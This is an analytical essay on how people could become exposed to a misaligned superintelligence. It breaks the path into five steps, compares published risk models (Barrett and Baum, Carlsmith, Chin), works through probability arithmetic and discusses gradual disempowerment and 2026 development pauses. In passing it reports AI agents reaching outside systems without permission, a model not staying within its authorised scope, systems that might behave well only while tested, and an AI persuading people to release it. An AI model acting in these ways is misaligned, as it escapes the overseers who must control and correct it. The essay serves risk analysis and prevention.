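Greenblatt also thinks a takeover could be fairly bloodless, as many human coups are. Critics answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, which an AI might not. They also argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, from about 25% to 35%.

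If Greenblatt's original figures are roughly right, some people would survive in about three-quarters of takeovers. This weakens the claim that everyone would be exposed to death, but it adds little to the case for refuges, because most survivors would owe their survival to the AI's motives rather than to being remote. Greenblatt mentions an AI that boils the oceans while keeping people in a shelter. Those people would be completely exposed to the AI, since it could stop maintaining the shelter at any time. Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI may also include futures in which people survive but never regain control.

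Refuges have a better chance of helping when a takeover fails. Greenblatt notes that failed attempts could also kill many people, and that this is more likely if there are many rogue AIs, since one of them might benefit from starting a pandemic. If that AI then lost its power supply or its human helpers, an island that had closed its harbour in time would face much the same problem as in any other pandemic, because the AI could no longer search for survivors.

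## By what steps would people become exposed to such a system?

Nobody has built a misaligned superintelligence yet, so nobody is exposed to one. The change from no exposure to complete exposure, which Cooke wants to trace, can be divided into five steps:

1. Construction: someone builds a superintelligent system.
2. Misalignment: its goals conflict with human interests.
3. Access: it gains the means to act in the world, such as money, computers, machines or people who do what it asks.
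4. Failed control: people try to restrict it or shut it down, and fail.
5. Reach: its actions, or their effects, get to every population.

Everyone becomes exposed only if all five steps happen, though not necessarily in this order. For example, a company might connect a system to its bank accounts and factories before anyone discovers what its goals are.

### Who could interrupt each step?

The companies that train AI systems decide whether to build a superintelligence, and governments and investors can encourage or discourage them. How soon they could build one depends partly on how much of the research AI can take over, since AI that designs better AI might advance quickly from human level to superintelligence. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.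 The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These claims rest on OpenAI's own measurements, and people still set its research priorities.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposes halting development at this step, when automated research approaches a dangerous level. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, suggest review boards that could recommend stopping a risky project or its funding. They note that a board in one country might have no authority over research in another, and that any board could miss a secret project. Developers might also misjudge what they were building. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of a 1954 nuclear test whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because an ingredient they thought was inert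 was not.

Developers have the most influence over misalignment, because they choose how to train and test a system. They also have a commercial reason to reduce it, since customers want systems that follow their instructions. Nielsen notes that airlines have cut deaths per passenger about fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because crashes cost them so much. He expects markets to do much less about harms that take a long time to appear or affect other people.

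Current alignment methods don't always work. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing caught the problem before release in that case, but it would be less useful if a system could recognise a test and behave well until its release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts at a workshop raised a similar concern about today's evaluations.

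A system can gain access with or without people's consent. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached outside systems without permission. More often, people give AI systems access on purpose, because being able to pay bills or run machinery makes a system more useful. Many more people make decisions at this step than at the earlier ones, since every bank, hospital and power company can decide what its AI may control. The main safeguard is confinement, Barrett and Baum's term for limits built into a system's hardware or software. For example, engineers could design a system that only answers questions, although it might still use its answers to persuade someone to release it.

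People have so far been able to stop the systems they built, but a superintelligence might be harder to stop, especially if it appeared suddenly. Barrett and Baum distinguish a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI improves itself too fast for people to intervene, from a *soft takeoff*, which gives them time to respond. In a soft takeoff, engineers might cut off the system's computing power, and other AI systems might help restrain it.

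Optimists expect institutions to deal with problems as they arise, as governments did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nielsen, in his 2025 essay, thinks this approach works well for most inventions but worries that a sudden advance could come too fast for institutions to respond. His example is Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. One anecdote can't show how often experts miss such advances, but Leahy was about as senior and well qualified as an adviser could be.

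No single company or government controls the system's reach, and the right intervention depends on the method of attack. Islanders can close their harbour against a disease, but only the states that regulate chemical plants could prevent large-scale production of the greenhouse gases in RAND's scenario. Nothing that AI systems did in 2025 or 2026 came close to this step, so the evidence about it consists of scenarios.

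### Which steps do the published models include?

Engineers in the nuclear industry use fault trees to work out how a reactor could fail. They start with an accident and trace it back through the events that could cause it. An AND gate in the tree means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum start with a catastrophe that a superintelligence causes. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

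- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a "seed AI" that can begin the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nobody deters it from acting on them.

They then divide some of these conditions further. For instance, they group attempts to make the goals safe into three approaches, each of which could fail in five ways, either before or during takeoff. That makes 30 places where safety research might help.

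Barrett and Baum don't estimate any probabilities, because many of them are highly uncertain. In two places they aren't sure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate, so they write "AND/OR?". The choice can greatly change the probability of a catastrophe. For example, if two safety measures each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is 25% if both must fail and 75% if one failure is enough.

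In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
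| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the individual figures are enough to double the total. For example, if the two figures of 40% became 46%, the two of 65% became 75%, and the 80% became 92%, the product would be 10.4%.

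Chin describes separate pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control but gives no probabilities. In the sudden version, which comes from a work of fiction, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity dies out. The table compares the three models at each of the five steps.

| Step | Barrett and Baum | Carlsmith | Chin (sudden version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Included | Included, with the incentives | Included |
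| Misalignment | Included, as three conditions | Included | Assumed |
| Access | Part of failed containment | Part of seeking power | Included, as bioweapons and drones |
| Failed control | Included, as failed containment and deterrence | Part of the growth to permanent loss of power | Mostly left out, since the safeguards come earlier |
| Reach | Left out | Included only as loss of power | Appears only as the outcome |

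None of the models includes a separate step for how the system would reach people. Barrett and Baum don't specify what counts as a major global catastrophe, but they assume it requires more than a superintelligence with the power to dominate humanity. Carlsmith thinks a permanent loss of human power would almost certainly count as a catastrophe, so he doesn't need to ask whether the system could find a remote village. Chin acknowledges that arguments for a sudden takeover typically lack a detailed account of how extinction would physically happen.

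All three models also depend on the system having harmful goals. Nielsen argues that AI systems which obey their users could be just as dangerous, because they would speed up the discovery of destructive technologies. He compares aligning an AI system to making matches safe, whereas societies control fire mainly through building materials, fire codes and surveillance. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014. If he is right, a catastrophe could happen without the misalignment step. Chin covers some of these dangers in separate pathways for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

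### Multiplying the steps

Suppose construction has a probability of 0.8. If each earlier step has happened, suppose that misalignment, access and failed control each have a probability of 0.5, and reach has a probability of 0.4. These numbers are only for illustration. The probability that everyone becomes exposed is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04

or 4%. Now suppose the system could gain access by either of two independent routes, breaking into computers or persuading people to help it, and that each has a probability of 0.5. Both routes fail with a probability of 0.25, so the probability of access rises to 0.75 and the total to 6%. Closing one route would bring the total back to 4%, which cuts the risk by a third.

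This result depends on the routes being independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Five steps form ten pairs that might be related in a similar way, and ten steps form 45.

The developers' habits could also link the steps. Suppose there is an even chance that they turn out to be careful or careless. If they are careful, misalignment, each access route and failed control all have a probability of 0.2, and if they are careless, 0.8. The average is still 0.5, but with a single access route the total is now

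0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) × 0.4 ≈ 0.083

or about 8%, which is twice the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the careless case, where everything tends to go wrong at once.

The shared cause also makes closing one route less useful. With two routes, the total is about 10%, so closing one cuts the risk by about a sixth instead of a third. Careless developers who close one route will probably leave the other open. Making carelessness less likely would help more. If its probability falls from 50% to 25%, the total with one route falls from 8.3% to 4.3%.

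Competition could be a shared cause of this kind. A company racing its rivals might shorten its tests, give its systems more freedom and hesitate to shut them down. Disaster researchers look for such causes using the Pressure and Release model, which Cooke summarises. They trace the unsafe conditions at a disaster site back to the pressures that produced them, and then to root causes such as economic and political systems.

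Conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's avoid part of the problem. When he estimates the chance that power-seeking grows out of control, he assumes that developers have deployed misaligned systems, and he can allow for what that suggests. People may not adjust their estimates enough, though, which would make the combined probability too low. Dividing a story into more steps can also make it too low, because ten steps that each seem 80% likely have a combined probability of only 11%. Carlsmith urges caution about attaching subjective probabilities to imprecise claims in an argument with many steps.

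A chain of steps also describes only one way that harm could happen. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models may give lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some of these ways.

### Exposure without a breach

People could also become exposed to AI without any system escaping. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. If AI systems replace people as workers, for example, governments and companies may have less reason to look after them, even if no AI tries to seize power. In Chin's similar pathway for gradual loss of control, useful AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from their jobs, until they can't afford basic necessities and have lost their autonomy.

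People can become exposed to an AI system by gradually coming to depend on it, with no identifiable day on which the exposure begins. Suppose a city's water company lets an AI system adjust its pumps. In the first year, the engineers could disconnect it in an afternoon. Over the next ten years, the company lays off most of the engineers and removes the hand-operated valves, while thousands of other companies make similar changes. By then, switching off the AI could leave the city without water.

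The five steps don't describe this process well. Thousands of customers grant access a little at a time, and people lose control because disconnecting the systems would cost too much, not because a system resists. The AI also doesn't have to be misaligned or superintelligent.

Chin draws a historical comparison with the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when a fall in US share prices briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion of market value. Prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, but traders had been handing their work over to algorithms for years. Since prices recovered so quickly, the crash is a better example of how exposure builds up than of how people permanently lose control.

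This process would be hard to stop at the beginning, because people want useful AI. Chin therefore looks for interventions later on, in how societies adopt AI and whether people can still meet their needs. Cooke describes another approach, from Charles Perrow's research on accidents. Perrow recommended adding buffers and delays to systems whose parts affect each other very quickly, so that people have time to respond. The water company could keep a week's supply in its reservoirs and have a crew regularly practise running the pumps by hand.

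Reliance on AI would not necessarily lead to a loss of power. People already depend on electricity, yet they still vote and own property. If AI took most jobs, governments could tax its owners and support everyone else. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore holds only if people lose their political influence as well as their wages. That is plausible, since strikes and tax revolts would be much less effective, but no country has yet been through it.

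### Is construction inevitable?

The case for inevitability rests mainly on competition. A company that stops development may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and governments worry similarly about rival states. Chin quotes David Sacks, then responsible for AI policy at the White House, as saying that the United States "must win the AI race". Even companies that worry about the danger feel this pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would now do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

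Nielsen rejects this kind of determinism. He accepts that the simplest inventions may be close to inevitable, but the number of possible technologies grows exponentially as inventions build on one another. People will therefore never invent most of them, and their ideas and institutions influence which ones they do. This is a good argument about technology in general, but it is less convincing about superintelligence, because several very rich companies are already trying to build it.

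Scientists have sometimes given up a dangerous line of research. In his 2025 essay, Nielsen notes that many of the researchers working towards mirror life publicly abandoned it once they understood the danger. But they had no customers waiting for a product or investors expecting a return.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are more relevant, because the company had strong commercial reasons to continue. It says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in late September and, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, an Associated Press report, said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

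Some of the industry's leaders have also called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. President Trump, however, vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

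The pauses show that a company can stop training while its rivals continue, but not that every capable developer could agree to stop for decades, or that a company would stay stopped if it began to fall behind. Cooke's complaint that people in the effective altruism movement long treated advanced AI as a "cosmic inevitability" still seems fair, because someone has to approve each training run.

Delay can be valuable even if someone will eventually build a superintelligence. With a 5% chance each year, the chance that someone builds one within 20 years is 64%. Halving the yearly chance lowers the 20-year chance to 40%. Over a long enough period both chances approach 100%, so a slower pace by itself only postpones exposure. The countries that kept out Covid-19 until vaccines arrived could vaccinate people before they were exposed. A delay in AI would be similarly useful if developers spent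 it learning how to align and control their systems.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's career shows that someone who fails to stop a technology can still make it less dangerous. Nielsen writes that Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing an atomic bomb. He knew that leaving would not stop the Allies from building theirs. In the 1950s he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which Nielsen credits with helping to bring about the nuclear treaties.

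### Is this hazard prevention under another name?

A sceptic might say that the five steps add nothing to existing work on AI safety. Researchers already try to align AI systems, and campaigners try to stop companies from building superintelligence. Both groups are trying to prevent a hazard. Until someone builds the system, calling people "unexposed" to it just means that it doesn't exist.

Liu and colleagues' classification gives the sceptic some support. They count AI as an indirect exposure, list misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability (a weakness that people create or keep on purpose), and elsewhere in the same chapter include AI among technologies that pose existential hazards. If AI belongs in all three categories, knowing the category doesn't help anyone decide what to do about it. "Intended" is also an odd description of misalignment, because most developers are trying to avoid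 it, and the word would better fit the work of people who want to end the world.

"Exposure" is a more useful term if it describes what a system can reach and "hazard" describes the system itself. Suppose one copy of a misaligned AI runs on a computer in a locked room with no outside connection, and another copy manages a country's ports. The hazard is the same because their goals and abilities are identical, but far more people are exposed to the copy that manages the ports.

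By this test, the sceptic is right about construction and misalignment, because a company that decides not to build a superintelligence, or aligns one, has prevented the hazard. But people can limit access and reach without changing the system, for example by keeping it away from the ports. Control involves both hazard and exposure, since deleting the system removes the hazard and cutting its network connection reduces exposure.

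The distinction also draws attention to different people, because a few AI companies and the governments that regulate them make most of the decisions about the hazard, while exposure also depends on port authorities, hospitals, power companies and anyone else who chooses what an AI system may control. The word "exposure" is a helpful prompt, but people can reach the same conclusion without it. Chin comes to a similar one without using the word in this way, arguing that many catastrophic risks from AI lie outside developers' control and that safeguards at the development stage are necessary but not sufficient.

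How much these other decisions could achieve depends on what the system can do. A port that keeps human crane operators and paper records can go on unloading ships when an ordinary AI system fails. A superintelligence might get around the same precautions within days by deceiving or bribing the operators, but even that delay could help if engineers elsewhere were trying to shut the system down.
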